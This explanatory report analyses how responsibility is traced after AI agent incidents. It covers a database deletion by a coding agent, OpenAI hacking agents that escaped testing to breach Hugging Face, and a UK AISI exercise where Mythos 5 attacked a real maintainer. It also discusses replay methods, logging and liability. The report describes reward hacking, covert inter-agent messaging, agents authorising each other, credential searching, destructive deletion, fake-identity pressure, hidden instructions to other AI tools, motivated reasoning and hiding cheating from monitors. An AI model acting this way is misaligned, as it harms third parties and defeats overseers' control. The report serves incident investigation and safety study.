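| Cursor | PocketOS has a plausible claim, but the cap makes it worth very little. | Require approval for destructive commands, and enforce it outside the model's instructions. |
| Anthropic | The harm was foreseeable, but carelessness is hard to prove and the economic loss rule probably blocks the claim. | Train the model to ask before destructive actions, and warn deployers about token-seeking. |
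| Railway | The case for carelessness is strongest here, but the cap applies unless PocketOS proves gross negligence. | Delay deletions, limit tokens by operation, and give customers a fast route to emergency recovery. |

The legal and CAST analyses agree fairly well about Railway's conduct but differ much more about what should follow from it. The law would probably leave most of the cost with PocketOS, which could protect only its own data. The CAST analysis focuses first on Railway, which could protect every customer by changing one part of its API. A court could give Railway an incentive to make that change by ordering it to pay, but $6,000 would be a weak incentive.

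### What Railway's 48-hour delay left uncorrected

By the following Tuesday, Railway had changed its API so that every deletion takes 48 hours to become permanent. It also delayed the deletion of backups. Railway could do this without anyone first settling who was to blame. If the delay had been in place on 24 April, PocketOS could probably have undone the deletion within minutes.

Abdelwahab wrote that the change means "this issue can't happen moving forward", which is true only of one command at one company. An agent with a database password can still erase the records inside a volume without deleting the volume, and no delay can undo an agent copying private data to the wrong place. The change also did not make Opus 4.6 more likely to ask before acting, or Cursor more likely to stop it.

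Tokens also remained a problem. Railway promised to reconsider how customers choose them, but its change to deletions did not narrow the permissions of tokens already in customers' files. Guardrails, its new product for restricting what team members can do, launched with two policies, neither of which concerned deletion. Railway also recommends that agents connect through a separate service that offers only a fixed set of tools. However, the PocketOS agent searched for a token when it met an obstacle, and an agent connected through this safer service could do the same.

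The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion before it ends. Crane noticed within minutes because customers used the database constantly. If an agent deletes a less used database at 4 p.m. on a Friday, the deletion becomes permanent at 4 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen. Railway could remove much of this risk by messaging the owner whenever anyone schedules a deletion and waiting for a reply before erasing anything.

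## What caused the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Several companies contributed to the PocketOS deletion, but here OpenAI was the model developer, deployer and user. It trained the models, built the agents and gave them their tasks. Hugging Face had no part in the tests, although OpenAI was one of its customers.

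OpenAI published its own investigation of the breach in August, and a nonprofit drew on it to sue the company in September. The two sides agree on most of the facts, but OpenAI mainly explained why its agents misbehaved, while the nonprofit will probably have to prove what the company knew.

### Four patterns in the agents' behaviour

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns that contributed to the breach. The first is reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in a way its trainers did not intend. During training, OpenAI told one agent to recreate some software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to copy the original and received a high reward, which made similar cheating more likely. Such cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the breach.

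The agents also rarely gave up. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, ExploitGym. Those 198 were 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one that some model had solved.

OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages for one another. OpenAI thinks they learned to do this from other training that had taught agents to cooperate.

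Finally, agents adopted one another's goals. One agent paused because its task did not cover attacking Hugging Face's real systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. Some agents that found the messages refused to join.

OpenAI's technical report calls all this "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is hard to accept because the same report describes reward hacking as a common problem, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May. In unrelated work that month, agents had also used other people's Hugging Face accounts without permission. The July tests involved tens of thousands of agents, so something that only one agent in 10,000 would do was likely to happen several times, and the agents could then share what they discovered.

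### Reduced safeguards and missed warnings

OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than it gives its customers. It turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking because they would have hidden what the models could do. That was a good reason to turn them off, but it doesn't explain why nobody was monitoring the agents' written reasoning. Monitoring would not have hidden the agents' abilities, and OpenAI already monitored reasoning in many training runs and for most of its internal coding agents.

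OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice the problem before the breach, which took place from 11 to 13 July.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. | The information did not reach the leaders who handled the July response. |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to the test and the message board. | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. |
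| 5 July | Responders found that agents had compromised an internal service. | They repaired the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July. |
| 19 July | Another alert led responders to the test. | OpenAI began stopping the test and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. |

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. But on-call security responders had traced an alert to it eight days earlier. An investigator using CAST would ask why letting the test continue made sense to those responders. The technical report records their advice but not their reasons for it.

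Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the breach. The tests were interrupted in early July, and the agents built a new message board the day after they resumed. An earlier stop would have helped only if OpenAI had also worked out what the agents were doing, or added monitoring, before restarting the tests.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. An alert also doesn't prevent a breach if staff let the test continue, as they did in June. OpenAI has therefore added a rule that responders should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The June alert was genuine, so the rule would have required a pause if somebody had rated the alert as severe.

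### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI also invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's report did not give the number of attackers, but the company confirmed METR's figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

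OpenAI also says that in later experiments, a model's tendency to attack computer systems outside its task could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software that surround the company's public products. A hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of the 700 agents, and one might have been enough to find a way in. But the agents recruited one another, so a small reduction at the start could have prevented many from joining.

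The reviewers also disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR found that by the time of the attack, they already had a way to produce the answer to any task. They believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. OpenAI partly accepts METR's account, which matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' main motive, while rewarding them for reporting an impossible task and stopping might have.

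OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May warning. The agreed scope also left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked, and how well OpenAI had investigated and responded. METR and Redwood therefore could not check most of the organisational causes. At OpenAI's request, they considered whether ExploitGym had contributed. The 198 unsolved tasks made this a reasonable question, but outside researchers had built ExploitGym, while OpenAI had done the training. OpenAI published unflattering findings about that training, but the reviewers did not verify them.

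The reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach, and METR describes them as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the review, although METR says the report notes any removal that was important to the conclusions.

METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI twice invited the reviewers back to see more data. But METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to the evidence would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

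### The lawsuit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST accuses the company of breaking California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer system without permission or causing such access. LASST also relies on AB 316, a California statute that bars the defence that an AI acted on its own.

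The computer-access statute lets the owner of an affected system sue, but LASST does not own Hugging Face's computers. It therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires it to show an injury of its own. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the breach. In 2023, California's highest court accepted that diverted staff time can support such a claim, as long as the organisation did not spend it on the lawsuit.

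LASST wants an injunction and its legal fees, but no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

Hugging Face has not joined the suit. In July its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for the agents' full records and $100 million in computing power, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. OpenAI had not agreed to either request when the article appeared.

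LASST's aim is unusually close to that of a safety investigation. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes an injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to develop AI differently. But the main order LASST requests would only forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers without authorisation, including through its agents. Such an order gives engineers little idea of what to change. It might not have covered the July breach, because OpenAI did not discover its agents' involvement until a week later.

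### Which findings does the claim need?

| Finding | Use in preventing a repeat | Use in LASST's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded cheating. | Change what training rewards. | LASST can ignore it. |
| Models had never solved 198 tasks. | Remove broken tasks and reward agents for stopping. | It supports criticism of the tests but is not essential. |
| Agents communicated without permission. | Isolate agents from one another. | It matters mainly because staff saw it happening. |
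| Agents adopted one another's goals. | Teach agents to distrust such messages. | LASST can ignore it. |
| OpenAI reduced its safeguards. | Monitor tests as well as products. | It connects the company's own decision to the breach. |
| Staff saw warnings in May and June. | Decide in advance who must stop a test. | It is evidence of what OpenAI knew. |

Because LASST seeks no damages, it can also ignore some questions that would matter in most tort cases. It does not need to value Hugging Face's losses, and a jury would not have to divide them between OpenAI and anyone else whose mistakes helped the agents.

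Proximate cause should not be a serious obstacle under the Third Restatement's risk test either, because the main reason to test hacking agents carefully is the risk that they will break into someone's systems.

The "knowingly" requirement is harder to meet. According to Lotz, LASST argues both that the agents acted knowingly and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The evidence about the agents is strong, because some of them recorded in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. But LASST would still have to persuade a court that an AI agent can know something and that its knowledge counts as the company's, because AB 316 does not settle either point.

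The evidence about the employees is weaker. American courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in their work. An engineer would regard the failure to pass on the May warning as a cause of the breach, but a court may not accept that failure as an excuse. Even so, although staff saw agents reaching the internet in May, nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they knew of any attack on Hugging Face. Willful blindness usually means deliberately avoiding the truth about something one strongly suspects. Resuming the tests two days after finding a compromised system looks more like carelessness.

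Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a similar problem in British law, where the 1990 computer-misuse statute is harder to apply if the real fault was negligence or recklessness in designing or containing the system. Hugging Face could avoid this difficulty by suing for negligence, which does not require proof that OpenAI knew about the attack. LASST can partly avoid it by also calling OpenAI's conduct an unfair business practice, an argument that may not require such proof.

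Courts and engineers both need to know whether a similar breach is likely to happen again. A judge has little reason to order a company to stop doing something it is unlikely to repeat, so OpenAI's new safeguards and its description of the breach as a rare combination of events could both help it in court. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST cites other incidents that came to light after July, including one involving Australian government websites, as evidence that the agents will probably break out again.

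### Who decided where the inquiry stopped?

OpenAI limited its report to technical lessons and postponed a review of how its staff responded. The report therefore states that training rewarded cheating and that on-call staff let a test continue, but not who decided to run the test without monitoring or what pressure they were under. After the Uber crash in Tempe, the NTSB traced similar failures to the company's safety culture. OpenAI's later review may also examine safety culture, but OpenAI can decide whether to publish it.

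The published findings still have value, because OpenAI has the best access to its own records and disclosed several facts that an opponent could use against it. But it had a legal interest in the result as well as a safety interest. According to the technical report, CrowdStrike, the security company that checked key findings, was among the experts retained to assist OpenAI's outside lawyers.

Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. The instructions matter because OpenAI was the user as well as the developer. If it never told the agents to stay inside the test, that omission is one of the causes, along with any weakness in their training. METR and Redwood did agree to study the instructions, among other questions.

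LASST's complaint has a different gap. It treats OpenAI as a single defendant, so it doesn't need to establish which team could have prevented the breach. Much of its account also comes from the August reports, so its description of what OpenAI's managers knew starts from what the company chose to publish.

Public authorities may be able to learn more. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that 15 states have told it to preserve documents. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but that duty begins when a model reaches the market, and the main model in the breach never reached it.

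METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants these researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. The reviewers at OpenAI could not run the main model because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the breach. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented them from testing whether the model would attack again if one condition, such as the impossible tasks, were changed.

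## Can the contribution of each party be traced and measured?

After an incident, both a court and an engineer would want to rerun the agent, which the outside reviewers at OpenAI could not do. Rerunning it requires records of the agent's prompts, its tool calls and their results, the versions of the model and its settings, the agent's permissions, and any human approvals.

### Records that test each suspected cause

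Ezell and colleagues treat each suspected cause of an incident as a hypothesis and ask what information would test it. They sort that information into activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the agent's tools. An investigator might apply their framework to the furniture shop's $4,800 payment on a false invoice.

| Suspected cause | Type of factor | Record that would test it | Likely holder |
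|---|---|---|---|
| Training had rewarded confident answers. | System | Training documents and access to the same version of the model | Model developer |
| The standing instructions never mentioned the list of orders. | System | The instructions in force that day | Software company |
| The list was unavailable when the agent tried to open it. | Contextual | The tool call and the error message | Software company |
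| The agent could pay anyone. | Contextual | The permission settings and their history | Shop |
| The agent opened the list and misread it. | Cognitive | The text it received and its chain of thought | Software company or model developer |

The shop holds only one of these records, the one most likely to count against it. An investigator would also want to know how long the manager took to approve the payment, because approval within two seconds would suggest that the manager had not read the summary.

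Version histories matter because a small change can alter an agent's behaviour. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company traced this to a change in its standing instructions. A log that recorded only the model's name would not have shown the cause. Even good records may leave doubt about the cause. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI could only suggest that several changes had combined to cause it, although each had looked beneficial alone.

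Investigators also have to search the records properly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents in which the company's models had entered real systems without permission. While assembling files for METR, Anthropic came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth incident among them.

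### The agent's own account

Investigators should not rely on an agent's explanation of what it did, like the one the PocketOS agent gave after deleting the database, even though it is the easiest evidence to get. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, shows why.

In July 2026 AISI gave agents a hacking exercise, which was to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models and records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread across ten runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Those 17 came from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

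In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. It also left hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

In October AISI (2026) published an investigation into how the model's misalignment had contributed to the attack. During the attack, the agent had called the maintainer a "persona", as if they were a character in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, asked the model whether the maintainer was real and identified 15 kinds of bad argument in its answers. Mythos 5 often cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. Sometimes it cited the date, 2026,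 as a sign that the environment was fake. Every bad argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

The answers also changed as the attack went on. The researchers repeated their questions after every turn in 25 simulated runs, and Mythos 5 increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated. But another AI model reviewed the new evidence and judged that it suggested the maintainer was real in 18 runs and simulated in only one. An investigator who asked the agent for its reasons afterwards might therefore be given a belief that it expressed less often before it acted.

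Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured completing tasks, but they didn't know enough about the training to confirm it. An agent's chain of thought at the time is better evidence than a later explanation, though developers can make it less reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite a finding that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the cheating.

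### Running the agent again

An investigator can carry out the but-for test on an AI agent through counterfactual replay, which means returning the agent to an earlier point, changing one condition and running it many times. Nobody can put a person back in the same moment to carry out the test this way.

An agent can summarise its work when the record of a long task becomes too big, then continue from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainers were outside the exercise's authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people. They ran the agent 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. A simulator produced realistic results for the agent's tool calls, so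 nothing reached the internet.

With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, either attempting it or preparing for it. When the researchers asked it separately, it generally answered that attacking would harm a real person. After they added a section ordering the agent not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

These results help separate two possible causes. The clarifications alone prevented no attacks, so the lack of that information was not a but-for cause in these replays. The order seems to have prevented 22 of 25 attacks, or 88 per cent, which is well above the more-likely-than-not threshold. With so few runs, the true attack rate under the order could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent, but even at 31 per cent the order would have prevented most attacks. However, the agent received the order inside its own summary, along with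 all 16 clarifications. The order alone, placed in AISI's original instructions, might have worked better or worse.

The researchers also varied the model, putting eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts at a hacking exercise.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its chain of thought for not doing so |
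|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical barriers |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

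The choice of model clearly affected the results, but the percentages alone are a poor guide to which models are safe. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because it met or expected obstacles, so it might deliver attacks where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8 reached its length limit before the end of 153 of its 200 runs.

### What the replays say about Anthropic and AISI

Anthropic developed Mythos 5, which carried on after reading that its target was a real person outside the exercise. Anthropic is best placed to correct that weakness. Its later models attacked far less often, which suggests that the weakness may be correctable, but not that Anthropic could have corrected it by July.

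AISI was both deployer and user. It had given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and did not monitor the test live. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the rules. AISI acknowledges that these choices contributed, and that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

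We don't need a replay to know that an agent without internet access could not have contacted the maintainer. The effect of the faulty prompt is much harder to guess, because some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI could have tested this effect by making the task look solvable in the replays, but it varied only the information about the maintainer and the choice of model. The replays therefore reveal more about Anthropic's contribution than about AISI's. That focus was reasonable for a study of alignment, but AISI was investigating its own test, as OpenAI had done. It is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

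### Limits of replay

An agent's outputs are partly random, so a single replay proves little, and an investigator has to compare rates across several replays. Even then, the restored run may differ from the original in ways nobody notices. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved a test environment at 24 points and restored several copies of each, using a fixed script in place of a model. The copies always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run at nine of the 24 points when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20 per cent of the time.

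The saved files omitted the position in the random number sequence that decided when a tool would fail. Once the researchers restored that position, every copy matched the original. The earlier differences did not change the final result in this experiment, but they might in a real incident. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who relies on a replay to measure and report how closely an unedited restored run matches the original. AISI's replays started from an edited summary and used a simulator, so they are better evidence of how Mythos 5 tends to behave than of what it would have done on the day.

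Editing an agent's history can also make it contradict the agent's environment. Suppose an investigator removes the mistaken merger from the history of the shop's customer-list task but leaves the merged record in the database. The agent then finds a change that, according to its history, it never made. To measure the merger's full effect, the investigator has to restart the agent from a point before the merger.

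Replay also requires the original model, which its developer may have changed or withdrawn. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In the 100 scenarios, the possibility of an alignment test came up in only 2 per cent of Mythos 5's runs, but much more often in those of Anthropic's newer models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models were safer or just better at recognising the test. In 89 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's runs, its chain of thought described its tool results as fabricated, so its 32 per cent attack rate is also hard to interpret.

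### Asking another AI to find the cause

Replay takes work, so researchers have also asked language models to read an agent's log and name the cause. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this called Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems of several AI agents working together on questions that often required web searches. Three experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the "decisive error", meaning a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. If there were several, the benchmark counts the earliest.

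The best methods named the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step 14.2 per cent. Those scores come from models available in early 2025, such as OpenAI's o1, and current models would probably do better. The experts also found the work difficult. They spent about 84 hours on it and were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their labels before they discussed them.

The design has two weaknesses that better models would not remove. Choosing the earliest decisive error is a stop rule, and an engineer who could more easily fix a later error has no reason to follow it. The labels also name only agents and their steps, so a model can score perfectly without identifying who gave the agents their tools. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the related criticism that a single label does not suit failures with several reasonable explanations, and it offers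 a benchmark that accepts more than one.

The experts also judged from the logs what a correction would have done. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that someone who only reads a finished log cannot distinguish a cause from something that happened alongside the failure. They describe a 2026 successor, Who&When Pro, whose 12,326 labels come from replaying runs with one deliberately inserted error. This makes the labels more reliable, but most real incidents are more complex than a failure with one planted error.

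### AUDITA

A log is also only as trustworthy as the company that kept it. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) presents AUDITA, a system for teams of AI agents and robots. It tries to make the record hard to forge before it looks for causes. Each agent signs its messages with a digital key, lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and states its intended effect. A recorder adds the messages to a file that nobody can alter without detection. Anyone can then check who wrote each message, what order the messages came in, and whether any are missing.

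When something goes wrong, AUDITA discards messages whose effects never reached the harm and grades the rest by how far the harm depended on them. It then replays the incident without each suspected cause and reports only those whose removal makes the harm less likely. The report covers duty, breach, causation and harm separately, so it can show that an agent broke a rule but made no difference to the harm by doing so.

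Du and Chen tested AUDITA on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems, where its errors in assigning responsibility were about a third of those of a language model acting as judge. They also built a benchmark, CulpaBench, from the patterns of real robot accidents. AUDITA identified the responsibility they had built into the cases, and forged records did not change its verdicts. It also usefully assigned no blame for genuine accidents, whereas the language model judges always assigned it to someone. However, Du and Chen designed both AUDITA and the benchmark, and the benchmark's cases have clearer answers than a dispute among four companies.

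AUDITA's guarantees depend on assumptions that recent incidents would have broken. All influence between agents has to pass through the recorded channel, but OpenAI's agents built their own message board, and the PocketOS agent found its token in a file. Exact replay requires a fixed copy of the model, so AUDITA can offer only statistical support for a commercial model that runs on its developer's servers. AUDITA can find an agent culpable only if the agent broke a registered duty, whereas a court can find a company careless even if nobody had written the relevant duty down.

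### The degree of responsibility

AUDITA's grades use a formula from the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern. A party's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make that party's conduct decisive.

Suppose a committee votes 11–0. Five other members would have to switch sides before any one voter could decide the result, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, each of the six majority voters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

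The six winners' degrees add up to 6, which is why the formula cannot divide a loss. Du and Chen state that the degrees are not shares. In the false invoice case, the agent's mistake, the manager's approval and the bank's $5,000 threshold were all necessary, so each has a degree of 1. Dividing the loss by three would make the bank responsible for a third of it, even though the bank had followed a reasonable rule. A jury that applies comparative fault considers how badly each party behaved, which the formula does not measure.

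The degree does not rank fixes either, since all three causes of the payment have the same degree but some are much easier for the shop to change. It can also change when a fix is as useful as before. Suppose a courier's agent had also sent the woman's new address to her former husband on the same day. The degree for the shop's missing approval step would fall from 1 to 1/2 because he would have learned the address anyway, but adding the step would be just as useful for the shop's next thousand emails.

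The calculation is more useful for factual cause. Du and Chen prove that, in the kinds of scenario they studied, their test for whether something was a cause at all gives the same answers as the NESS test. The calculation could help a court with harms that had several sufficient causes, as long as the court doesn't turn the grades into percentages.

### When several companies' agents are involved

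The shop's agent might ask a bookkeeping agent from another company to check an invoice, and that agent might ask a third company's agent to look up the supplier. The third agent reports that it found no record. The bookkeeping agent passes this on as "no problems found", and the shop's agent tells the manager that the invoice is fine. The manager, who approved the payment, may not know that the other two agents exist.

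Srinivasan points out that in such a chain, no person chose the combination of agents, whereas the law on component parts assumes that a manufacturer selected the parts in advance. A court also cannot easily divide fault without a record of what passed between the companies. Srinivasan therefore wants regulators to require a log at every handoff, showing which agent acted, its instructions, its output and its developer. A common identity standard would connect each agent to a company, and legislators would decide how those companies share liability. One option is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless that developer proves otherwise.

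The case for such logs is strong, because in the invented chain a single log line would show where "no record" became "no problems". Some of the technology already exists. Srinivasan mentions published conventions for recording agents' tool calls and decisions, and work by NIST, the US standards agency, on agent identity.

The drawback is that every company in the chain would keep a copy of whatever passed through it. In the customer list case, those copies could include the woman's secret address, and a thief could steal it from any of the companies. Logs can also expose a company's prompts and business methods to its competitors.

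Restricted access would reduce both problems. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a small number of researchers from each could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without the sensitive details. Companies could also keep their own logs and give the other parties only a digital fingerprint of each entry, so that those parties could detect any later change without seeing the text. A court or regulator could then order disclosure of the entries it needed.

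Regulators could also require detailed logs only for risky steps, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. That would protect people's privacy much better. However, the logs would have recorded the shop's email to the former husband but not the mistaken merger that led to it.

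## Which approach prevents more repeats?

Even a perfect log of an agent's mistake won't prevent a repeat unless somebody uses it to change the agent or the systems around it. Liability gives a company a financial reason to make changes but rarely makes clear which ones are needed. A safety investigation produces specific recommendations, but the company can usually ignore them.

### The case for liability

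In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. To decide whether the owner had been careless, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Under the Hand formula, omitting a precaution is careless if B is less than P × L. If the precaution would reduce the risk without eliminating it, B is compared with the reduction in P × L.

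Suppose the furniture shop receives 50 false invoices a year, each for $4,800. If the manager relies on the agent's summaries, the chance of paying each one is 0.002, and the expected loss is 50 × 0.002 × $4,800 = $480 a year. A list of approved payees that the agent cannot change would prevent almost all of that loss. If the list takes up $300 of the manager's time each year, the shop is careless not to have one. But if the manager compared every invoice with the order book, the chance would fall to 0.0004 and the expected loss to $96, which is less than the cost of the list, so the shop could reasonably do without it.

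Now suppose the software company has 5,000 such customers and could build the lists for all of them from their past payments for $200,000 a year. That is $40 a shop instead of $300, and the lists would prevent about $2.4 million in losses. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party that can prevent a loss most cheaply the "cheapest cost avoider". Making that party pay for the loss gives it a reason to prevent it, and saves everyone else from spending more to try.

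With AI agents, the cheapest cost avoider depends on what each party can change and what it knows. The shop's bank can stop any payment but does not know what the shop ordered. The shop knows what it ordered but cannot retrain the model. The software company is well placed because it controls the payment tool and can see the same mistake across thousands of customers. It would lose that advantage if the manager gave the agent the shop's bank password, because the agent could then pay people without using the company's tool. New information can also shift responsibility. Once a developer warns deployers that its model searches for credentials, they can easily keep credentials away from it, although the developer might still be able to solve the problem for everyone at lower total cost by retraining the model.

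Lawsuits can also uncover information. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that private lawsuits have helped start car recalls, and studies that found reputational harm deters companies more than damages do.

### Where the threat of liability is weak

Only about 2 per cent of negligently injured patients sue, and one in six valid claims receives no payment, according to Engstrom's (2015) review for the law site Jotwell. Doctors and their insurers therefore pay for roughly 1.7 per cent of negligent injuries. If the software company paid for the same proportion of its customers' $2.4 million losses, it would expect to pay $40,000 a year, so it would save money by not spending $200,000 on the lists. A court could still find the company negligent under the Hand formula, but few cases would reach court.

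Nobody knows the real proportion for AI agents, but few shops would hire a lawyer over $4,800. *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law* points out that some patients sue just to learn whether anyone was negligent. Someone harmed by an agent may not even know a company was using one.

Contracts can weaken the threat further, as the liability caps did in the PocketOS case. Lawsuits are also slow. The jury in *Benavides*, the Autopilot case, reached its verdict more than six years after the crash. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. At that pace, a verdict that took six years would probably concern an agent that nobody used any more.

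The threat is weakest for harms larger than a company can pay for. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets might cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns follow from those figures, assuming the developer always pays for the harm until its money runs out.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Developer's cost plus expected liability |
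|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is the best for everyone except the developer. It costs $150 million more than the advanced programme and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. But the basic programme is the cheapest for the developer, because the developer can never lose more than $5 billion.

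Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives such a developer a better incentive than strict liability, since a careful developer pays no damages. This holds if a court accepts the advanced programme as careful, because the developer would then spend $50 million instead of $60 million. But a court following the Hand formula would require the comprehensive programme, and a purely self-interested developer would choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy rather than spend $200 million. On these numbers, accepting the advanced programme would therefore produce more safety than requiring the comprehensive one. Real developers may care about more than money, though Ramakrishnan warns against assuming that they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

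Liability can even make a developer less careful. A company that expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so it may take bigger risks to try to earn enough to survive. Ramakrishnan calls this a "gamble for resurrection" and fears that a developer in financial trouble would rush even more to build more powerful AI.

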